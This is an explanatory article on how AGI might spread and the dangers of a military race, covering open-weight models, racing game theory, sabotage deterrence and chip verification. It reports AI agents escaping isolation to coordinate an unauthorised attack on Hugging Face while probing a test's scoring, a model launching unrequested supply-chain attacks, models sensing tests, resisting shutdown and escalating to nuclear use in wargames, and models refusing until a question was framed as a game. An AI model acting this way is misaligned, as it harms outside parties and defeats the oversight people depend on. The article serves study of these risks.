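Model weights are a computer file. A model with a trillion weights, each stored as one byte, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours. A machine that can run it might cost several hundred thousand dollars, but customers can rent one by the hour.

An AGI's stolen weights would be much more useful to a government than the bomb design that Soviet spies delivered in the 1940s. The Soviet Union still needed reactors, plutonium and four years to build a bomb, whereas a government with a suitable data centre could use the weights the same day. It would not necessarily know how to train the next model, so a country that relied on theft would have to keep stealing. Owners can also guard the weights closely, and nobody has publicly shown that a government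 has stolen those of a leading model.

A model can leak without a government's involvement, though. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online.

More often, the developer publishes the weights. People can then run the model privately, adapt it and pay only for computing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists these benefits but warns that release is irreversible. The developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Nobody could confirm that every copy of the file had been deleted, in the way that inspectors could confirm the destruction of 72,000 tonnes of chemical warfare agents.

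Defenders use open models too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article also quotes a critic who thinks attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

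Encryption, software that scrambles messages, is a useful precedent. In a study comparing AI with encryption, nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering, RAND stressed how differently governments have to treat physical and non-physical assets. US law once classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, which soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. In 1995 a university press published the program's code as a book, which readers abroad could scan back into a computer. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its restrictions.

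PGP was small enough to print and ran on any computer, so it was easier to spread than a trillion weights would be. It also had one main author, whereas only a few companies can currently train a leading AI model. A government could regulate those companies more easily than it could regulate every programmer, but this would only control who trains new models, and people could still copy existing ones.

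### How far behind are open models?

The delay between a closed model and an open one of similar ability gives a rough idea of how quickly AGI might spread. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general ability was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the delay had grown slightly since October 2025, when the estimate was three months.

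UK AISI's July 2026 estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months covers only cyber skills. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. It also warns that nobody can tell from these figures whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that closed models made in April.

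Later tests suggest that they have not closed the gap. In October Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months in cyber skills. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but remained far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, had judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open model for cyber tasks at its release but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed models.

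The general estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and found that the public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's index, its four-month estimate would become seven or eight months. However, according to the same analysis, private tests may overstate the gap because the outside companies that host open models for them may run the models badly. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, adds that standard comparisons give every model the same simple tools, whereas developers train their models to work with more elaborate ones.

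A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI calculated that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and a model seven months ahead about 2.8 times as long. That could matter a great deal to an army whose enemy had the better model.

The closed models' lead would matter much less to someone who needed one particular ability. If a closed model became good enough in January to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and open models followed four to seven months behind, anyone could download a model with that ability starting sometime between May and August. Further improvements to the closed models would not take that ability away.

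Open models are already good enough for some practical attacks. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser. The developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. In AISI's network simulation, a full attempt with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46.

The lag depends on companies choosing to give away expensive models, and they may stop. Epoch AI's table shows that Meta and Alibaba, which both became known for open models, have kept some of their strongest recent ones closed. If every developer did the same, outsiders would have to steal the weights, train their own models, or use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Distillation copies only some of the original's abilities.

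### Dumbacher's argument

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025) that analysts are comparing AGI with the wrong technologies. She distinguishes kinetic technologies, which act physically, from non-kinetic ones such as the internet, radio and automation, and places AGI in the second group because it is information technology. A bystander cannot see anyone using it, and it has no military effect until somebody connects it to something such as a fighter jet or a water plant.

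Governments have treated the two groups differently. Aircraft, chemical weapons and nuclear fission all led to binding treaties, some with inspectors. For cyberattack, UN expert groups have produced only voluntary guidelines, and no international agreement has restricted automation. Dumbacher thinks this is because people find it hard to see the harm that information technology does, and because leaders feel little urgency about controlling it if that means giving up a national advantage. She expects AGI to spread as cyberattack and automation did, through many uses, and to add to older dangers without replacing them.

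Her classification is a good guide to what governments can see, but it does not predict spread very well. Armed drones are as kinetic as any missile, yet they spread anyway. The Soviet Union violated the binding treaty on biological weapons for two decades. Radio is a counterexample in the other direction, because countries accepted the International Telecommunication Union's binding treaty rules on its use. They did so because transmitters that share a frequency interfere with each other, so everyone gains from coordination, whereas restraint in AI offers no such immediate benefit.

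### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argued that two things determine who adopts a military innovation. One is how much it costs, which depends partly on whether civilian industry already makes the main parts. The other is how much an organisation has to change to use it, which he calls organisational capital. Old, successful armed forces often find such change difficult because it threatens the careers and habits that served them well.

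Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and reorganisation. Britain had one in 1918, but only a few navies ever learned to fight with fleets of them, because this took new ships, new pilots and admirals willing to give battleships a smaller role. Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive but required less reorganisation, so a government that could afford them could usually fit them into its existing forces. Suicide bombing cost very little but required a great deal of organisational change. Horowitz found that young groups adopted it readily, while older ones with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not.

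On Horowitz's theory, AGI would spread in two stages. At first, only a few companies and states could afford to train it. Once a model was published, others could use it cheaply, partly because civilian firms had already paid for the research. Organisation would then matter more than money. A large army might take years to rearrange its staff, data and chains of command, while a gang of hackers with no bureaucracy could start in an afternoon. The theory therefore suggests that AGI could reach small attackers before most armies had learned to use it well, at least for attacks that need only software.

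In their article for AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn point out another difference from nuclear weapons. Even an old, crude atomic bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, so what matters is whether a state has one. AI's value rises gradually with its quality, and a three-year-old model would not have that effect. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Their argument suggests that the spread of second-rate AI is less dangerous between states. It is weaker for terrorism, because terrorists could still use an old model that has a single deadly capability.

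### How far the nuclear record applies

Dangerous technologies don't always spread to everyone who could build them, as the failed nuclear forecasts of the 1960s show, but most of what kept nuclear weapons rare has no counterpart in software. Each bomb needs its own supply of scarce fissile material, whereas any number of users can share one set of model weights. Copied files are also much harder to detect than nuclear plants. Governments gave up the bomb partly because it had little use except to threaten people, but few would agree to give up AI, since it could bring profits and better medicine. Chips are the main exception, because they limit who can train a leading model or run it on a huge scale.

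Alliances might still slow the spread among states, because a country under American protection has less need for its own military AGI, just as it has less need for its own nuclear weapons. But promises of protection would not dissuade terrorists from seeking AGI.

Healey mistook ability for intention, and predictions about AI could make the same mistake. Most people who download a powerful model will never attack anyone. But many more people would have to show restraint than with earlier weapons. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 25 governments could build a weapon and each had a 90 per cent chance of deciding not to, two or three would build it on average. If a million people could make a weapon with a downloaded model and 99.99 per cent of them chose not to, 100 would still go ahead.

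## What are the dangers of racing to build AGI for military advantage?

If AGI spread as quickly as today's AI models do, the first government to have it would soon lose its lead, so governments would have a reason to hurry. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might lose such a race, that the competition might start a war, or that people might lose control of the AI. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the gravest, because it would threaten the winner as much as everyone else.

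### Losing the race

American politicians often describe AI as a race with China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI, and President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States might not come first.

They also doubt that China is racing. They do not see the secrecy and strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the Chinese government does not talk publicly as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has been inconsistent too, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This evidence is inconclusive, because a government might hide a race for AGI as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons. But if China is not racing, an American rush could persuade it to start, as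 Mitre warned.

Haste could also help a rival catch up. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leading AI companies are far from ready to stop skilled government hackers. If a company neglected security to save time, it might build AGI first, but spies could then steal the model's weights.

#### RAND's two-country game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a single choice that two countries make at the same time. Each decides whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate, which means giving less attention to risk. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*, the benefit of adopting AGI later.

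If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, less than half. Acceleration by either country also harms both by an amount *c*, which covers the added risk of misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 20 per cent and *c* is 10. If both countries keep to the normal pace, each can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If only one accelerates, it can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 10 = 74, and the other can expect 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 26. If both accelerate, their chances are even again but each still loses 10, so each can expect 60 − 10 = 50.

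| | Country 2 keeps to the normal pace | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps to the normal pace | 60 each | Country 1 gets 26, Country 2 gets 74 |
| Country 1 accelerates | Country 1 gets 74, Country 2 gets 26 | 50 each |

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does: it gets 74 instead of 60 if its rival goes slowly, and 50 instead of 26 if its rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although they could have had 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In this model it arises whenever

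(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is a country's gain from being the only one to accelerate, before subtracting what it loses by doing so. Here it is 0.3 × 80 = 24, which is more than 10.

If the cost were 30, a country that accelerated alone would get only 54, so two countries at the normal pace would have no reason to change. But each would do better to accelerate if it expected the other to, because it would get 30 instead of 6. With these numbers, a government should choose the normal pace only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will too. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that countries need ways to check on each other.

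The model assumes that both governments agree about the danger. If they disagree, one complacent government can start a race. A government that rates the danger at 10 will accelerate whatever its rival does, and the rival's best response is to accelerate too, even if it rates the danger at 30.

The assumption that both countries face the full danger as soon as one accelerates may also make racing look more sensible than it is, because it means the second country adds no danger by joining in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. In the example, if a second reckless project added more than 24 to the danger, a country whose rival was already accelerating would do better to keep to the normal pace and accept that it would probably come second.

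Countries can also change their minds during the race, so an agreement to go slowly could work while AGI is distant but break down as it gets close. Suppose both countries promise to go slowly, and each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. With the original cost of 10, and leaving aside any profits made before AGI arrives, keeping the promise is worth 60. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, cheating is worth 0.1 × 74 + 0.9 × 50 = 52.4, so the promise holds. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, cheating is worth 62 and becomes the better choice. The agreement would never work if cheating went unnoticed.

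Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models the United States and China as players who can also sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both players choose sabotage. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as does adding wonder weapons or pre-emptive strikes to the model. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation.

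### Starting a war

A race for AGI could cause a war even if AGI never made a disarming first strike possible. One country might attack a rival to stop it from winning the race, the two might misjudge each other's strength, or their automated systems might escalate a small clash before anyone could intervene.

#### Preventive attack

In a preventive war, a country attacks because it expects its rival to become stronger. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor was a small-scale preventive attack against a country without nuclear weapons.

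James Fearon explained the logic in a 1995 article on the causes of war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally strong countries share something worth 100. In a war, each would win 50 on average but lose 20 from the fighting, so neither wants to fight. Then one learns that AGI will let its rival take 90 in a few years. If it waits, it will be left with 10, but if it fights now, it can expect 50 − 20 = 30. The rival could promise not to use its future strength, but nobody could make it keep the promise.

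A nuclear war would mean a loss far greater than 20, which makes waiting look much better. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Even if they took it seriously, bombing data centres might only delay a programme if its researchers and model weights survived elsewhere.

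But governments have taken such risks before. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself faster and faster, because the rival's lead might soon become permanent. The race could also raise the stakes of the dispute over Taiwan, which China claims and which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

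#### Misjudged strength

Governments can count missiles and aircraft in satellite photographs, but an AI system's military value is much harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI as imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments could study the same test results and each conclude that it was ahead. If both expected to win a war, neither would have much reason to back down.

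Secret cyberattacks could make this worse, because a government might enter a crisis confident in its air defences without knowing that an enemy had already hacked them.

The balance might also change faster than governments could keep up with. Brundage notes that the superpowers took years to develop the ideas and habits that made the Cold War fairly stable, such as mutually assured destruction and regular talks between their armed forces. He thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

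#### Less time to decide

On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones share index down by nearly 1,000 points, mostly within minutes. Brundage fears a military version, which he calls a "flash war". One side's automated system might misclassify a drone's movement as an attack and respond, triggering a response from the other side's system before any leader understood what was happening.

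No neutral authority can suspend a war the way a stock exchange can suspend trading. Hotlines between capitals might be too slow in an emergency unless governments had prepared for it in advance. Armed forces could reduce the danger by requiring a person to approve each attack, though a country racing for military advantage might see the delay as a weakness.

All of the nine nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But officials could keep this promise and still rely on AI to interpret warnings and suggest responses.

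#### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested what such advice might look like by having language models run fictional countries in wargames. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and a few arms races ended in the use of nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

Newer models have also chosen to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's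 choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, whereas strategic strikes hit an enemy's homeland. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a simulated accident after it had already made an extreme choice. None of the models ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which included surrender, even when they were losing.

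GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The result is still relevant to an AGI race, because a government that thinks its rival is months from winning also faces a deadline.

Jensen and colleagues found much less willingness to use nuclear weapons. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers produced 9,514 questions by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences about the danger. They asked eight models each question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

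On the escalation questions, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of their answers. They recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in only 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

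Repeated decisions could explain part of the difference between the two studies. A player in Payne's games made about 16 decisions per game. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance of at least one nuclear attack would be about 28 per cent. That is still far below Payne's figures, but his models also had to respond to escalating opponents. An adviser that seems cautious when answering one question could therefore be more dangerous in a long crisis.

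The advice was also inconsistent. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know whether asking again would produce different advice.

Even the language of a prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) placed nine models in a game about an imaginary resource called "oranium" and varied only the language of the instructions. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine took part once the researchers presented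 the decision as part of an academic game.

That is a reason to interpret all these experiments cautiously. A model that treats a crisis as a game may try to win it, and it loses nothing if cities are destroyed. Jensen and colleagues gave the models a fixed list of answers and did not put the same questions to human experts, so their study does not show whether people would have been more cautious. In an earlier US–China wargame without nuclear options, models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The experiments are good evidence that current language models give unreliable advice, but they do not predict what a future AGI would recommend or whether a president would follow its advice.

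#### The case for moving faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues that a fast, visible move to AGI would be safer than a long period of uncertainty. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are to building it. She draws on political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one country's attempts to protect itself make others feel less safe. If the other countries cannot tell whether a new system is for attack or defence, they assume the worst and arm themselves too.

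Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's plans and had repeated crises. The "missile gap" supports her point about uncertainty. In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs helped end the scare, and by September 1961 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers.

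Kreps also expects AGI to help keep the peace. For example, it could forecast how a blockade might affect an opponent's domestic politics, or warn leaders that their own plan was likely to provoke a wider war. Rival governments would be less likely to misread each other if their systems used shared rules and made similar forecasts. Governments would need to let others see test results and the amount of computing power involved, though they could keep the details of their models secret. She concedes that a country might gain an advantage by hiding its progress while others revealed theirs.

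The missile gap is better evidence for openness than for speed, because photographs ended the scare and building missiles faster would not have. But openness is also risky, because a government that could watch its rival approach AGI would know when it had its last chance to attack. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model of competing AI teams by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, found that the danger grew as teams learned more about one another's abilities, because a team with a rival close behind has more reason to skimp on safety.

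How much hurrying would help depends on how long the uncertain period would otherwise last. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so hurrying could remove many years of suspicion. Brundage predicted in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, hurrying would save little time and leave less of it for safety work. The arrival of AGI might not end the uncertainty, since people already disagree about whether it has happened.

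### Losing control of the AI

An AI agent pursuing a goal can try one method after another, including methods its operators never considered, whereas a bomb that fails to explode or hits the wrong place cannot look for another way to destroy its target. If the operators give the agent a goal and a list of restrictions, it may find that breaking a restriction is the easiest way to reach the goal.

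Part of the problem is that developers who train these systems with reinforcement learning reward behaviour they want, but cannot easily see why a system behaves that way. In every exercise in which commanders wanted to win, a military system that had learned to obey them would act the same as one that had learned to defeat the enemy. The difference might appear only when a commander ordered a ceasefire.

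More testing would not necessarily reveal the problem. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. Engineers don't have this difficulty with a bomb, which behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

Nuclear weapons and powerful AI also differ in how they can be controlled after deployment. American nuclear weapons have locks, called permissive action links, that prevent unauthorised use. If a powerful AI tried to avoid being switched off, as Bengio describes, a lock on it would have to keep out unauthorised people and also withstand the AI's own attempts to open it.

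Experts disagree about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of AI researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large threat to humanity's survival or that it poses none. There is now some evidence about a less dramatic problem, AI agents exceeding their orders.

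#### Agents that exceeded their orders

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, a real company outside the test. METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

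The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. With a similar delay in a military crisis, the victim could retaliate long before the attacker's government knew what its agents had done.

When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release, the model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its instructions in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to a September report by The Next Web. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they trust, as NotPetya did. OpenAI's automated filters against cyber misuse were switched off, so the figure does not show how often the public version would do this.

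The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in only 6.3 per cent of runs. Astra was not necessarily more inclined to exceed its orders, because the figures count only successful attacks, and the older model might have tried as often but failed more. Whether Astra was more inclined to attack or just better at it would make little difference to the victim.

Neither case involved a military system. The agents were doing hacking exercises, so their task already included attacking computers. Armed forces might also give their own agents narrower permissions or require human approval more often. The incidents therefore do not show how often a military agent would disobey, and they are not evidence that one would seek power or turn on its own side.

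They do show that capable agents can ignore the limits of a task, and that hundreds of them can do so together. The US military buys general-purpose models from the same companies, so its agents may behave the same way. A military agent told to disable an enemy's radar, for example, might break into a civilian supplier's systems in a neutral country because that was the easiest way in. The neutral country could not know that nobody had ordered the attack, just as Payne's models could not tell their opponents' accidents from deliberate moves.

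#### How racing makes control harder

A government or company racing to build AGI has little time for safety work. Brundage reported in 2025 that outside experts often had only days or weeks to test a new model before its release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain some of the change, but notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

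Fear of losing could also lead governments to accept enormous risks. In the example of RAND's game, accelerating was worthwhile as long as the shared cost was below 24. If the shared cost of losing control of AGI were 1,000, a government would accept up to a 2.4 per cent chance of it. If the government thought the gap between winning and losing was ten times larger, it would accept up to a 24 per cent chance. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of this kind of reasoning and compare it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

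Caution by most developers may not be enough. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Even well-meaning developers can misjudge whether a system is safe. If ten projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead with a dangerous system, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one did so.

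In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues instead that the United States should race, because a large lead would give it time to make superintelligence safe and then negotiate rules for everyone else. His argument makes sense if the leading country is more careful than its rivals. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might not wait for the United States to win, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States.

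The plan also requires the leading country to slow down when it is closest to AGI. A country six months ahead could spend at most six months on extra safety work before its rival caught up, and it would have to decide whether to stop without knowing if that would be enough.

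## What could restrain the weaponisation of AGI?

A country that does not trust a rival to slow down could threaten to force it to. In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that great powers deter one another from seeking world domination through AI by being ready to sabotage any project that came close. Other strategists would rather have countries agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them, or prepare to survive whatever their rivals build. All these ideas deal mainly with states, whereas a terrorist who has already downloaded a dangerous model has no data centre to sabotage or inspect.

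### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Suppose the United States were about to build superintelligence and China were well behind. China would be in danger, along with everyone else, if the Americans lost control of it, and would be at their mercy if they kept control. Either outcome would threaten China's survival, so it would try to disable the project first. American leaders who expected this would have less reason to start.

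This would not require a treaty, because each side would only have to recognise that its own project was vulnerable. The paper describes a ladder of attacks, each more dangerous than the last:

1. Spies read developers' messages and find out what a project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or weights, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs badly.
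3. Hackers openly attack data centres, for example through their cooling systems or power plants.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any developer could block all of these attacks. A data centre above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as normal construction and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers or disloyal staff could still reach it. They therefore think an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would fail, because satellites would easily spot it and China would not wait for it to finish.

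Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a government would have to attack first, over work that had not yet harmed anyone. It would need to notice the work in time, decide that the work had gone too far and accept the risk of war.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, roughly estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent.

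His figures also imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would attack and the United States would not back down. In some of those cases American companies might carry on in better-protected data centres, but others could lead to war between nuclear powers.

Delaney's review covers critics including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Peter Wildeford, Delaney's colleague at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It also covers a reply by Hendrycks and Khoja.

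#### Detection

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies would take only an undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack. But Delaney points out that stolen documents would show what a system can do now, and that it is harder to establish what it would make possible later. He adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so China might spy on the right laboratory and still not recognise the danger.

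Sabotage is most likely to work if the critical period lasts from a few months to a few years. A breakthrough in algorithms that produced superintelligence in days might leave a rival no time to react. If progress took many years, the rival could keep up, and there would be no decisive lead to prevent.

#### Red lines

A red line is harder to set for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and AI improves gradually. Even the most obvious one, the point at which AI starts to speed up its own development, is blurred. A developer could add chips and lengthen its training runs little by little without ever giving a rival a clear reason to act.

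Defenders of MAIM reply that a vague threat can still deter. NATO has not said exactly what would lead a member to shoot down a Russian drone, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no member ever would. A rival could also show where its limits are by starting with small attacks.

The secrecy of many small attacks is a problem. Hendrycks and colleagues see the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage, because sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a fault learns nothing about its rival's limits, and it might also blame its rival for a real accident.

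#### Escalation

China might hold back from attacking American data centres for fear of fierce retaliation, particularly if the United States had threatened it in advance. Delaney notes that AI is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim might see an attack as more hostile than the attacker intended. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary. To limit the danger, they want governments to spell out in advance how they would escalate, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a centre that only runs a consumer chatbot.

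MAIM also requires developers to remain vulnerable. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed it, suggests that governments could agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Delaney says someone who favoured MAIM might even oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was going on. But the paper also calls for companies to keep model weights away from terrorists, and a software flaw that lets in Chinese intelligence might also let in a criminal gang.

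Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They see the threat of sabotage partly as a way to make governments accept inspections.

### Agreements that countries can check

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and nobody could check that everyone had stopped. Miles Brundage thinks checking is possible, at least for the most advanced systems. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he calls for common standards, ways to check that they are met, and incentives to meet them.

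He looks for standards that both the United States and China would want. Neither gains if the other loses control of its AI, so both might accept rules on human oversight. Both would also prefer to keep the best models away from terrorists and small states, which could lead to minimum security requirements for perhaps the five to ten most capable projects.

Brundage would also extend the rules on weapons of mass destruction to what AI produces. One possible standard is that getting a dangerous ability out of a model should cost more than acquiring it another way. For example, if a criminal could hire a chemist for $100,000, getting the same help from the model would have to cost more.

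#### Counting chips

Verification would start with advanced chips, which few companies can make. But Brundage says that knowing where the chips are is not enough, because it does not show who controls them or how they are used.

He suggests asking each country or company to account for how its chips have been used. Inspectors would then try to keep the computing left unaccounted for, which he calls "dark compute", acceptably small. This is feasible because a chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second.

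Whether a hidden stock of chips counts as small depends on the danger. Suppose a country has a million chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second (about the speed of an Nvidia H100), and accounts for all but 50,000. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, those 50,000 could do about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, roughly eight times the usual estimate for training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Newer models have needed far more, so the hidden chips would probably not produce the world's best model, but they could run many copies of a stolen one.

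#### Telling military from civilian use

A data centre used to forecast the weather can look the same from outside as one used to plan air strikes, because both may have the same chips, electricity use and heat output. Brundage therefore doubts that outside observation alone could separate civilian from military use, or authorised from unauthorised use. He hopes inspectors could combine checks on software with hardware that reports on itself.

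Aarne and Petrie describe hardware of this kind, in which each AI chip would have a second processor that could verify what the chip had done and restrict what it did next. For instance, the processor might confirm that the chip had not been used in a forbidden training run, without revealing anything about the model.

Countries would need to trust the second processor, and each might suspect the others of building in a secret weakness. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency did this to two American encryption standards. One answer is to give every chip two such guard processors, designed and made by rival blocs. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. Nested casings, each made by a different bloc, could protect the processors from tampering.

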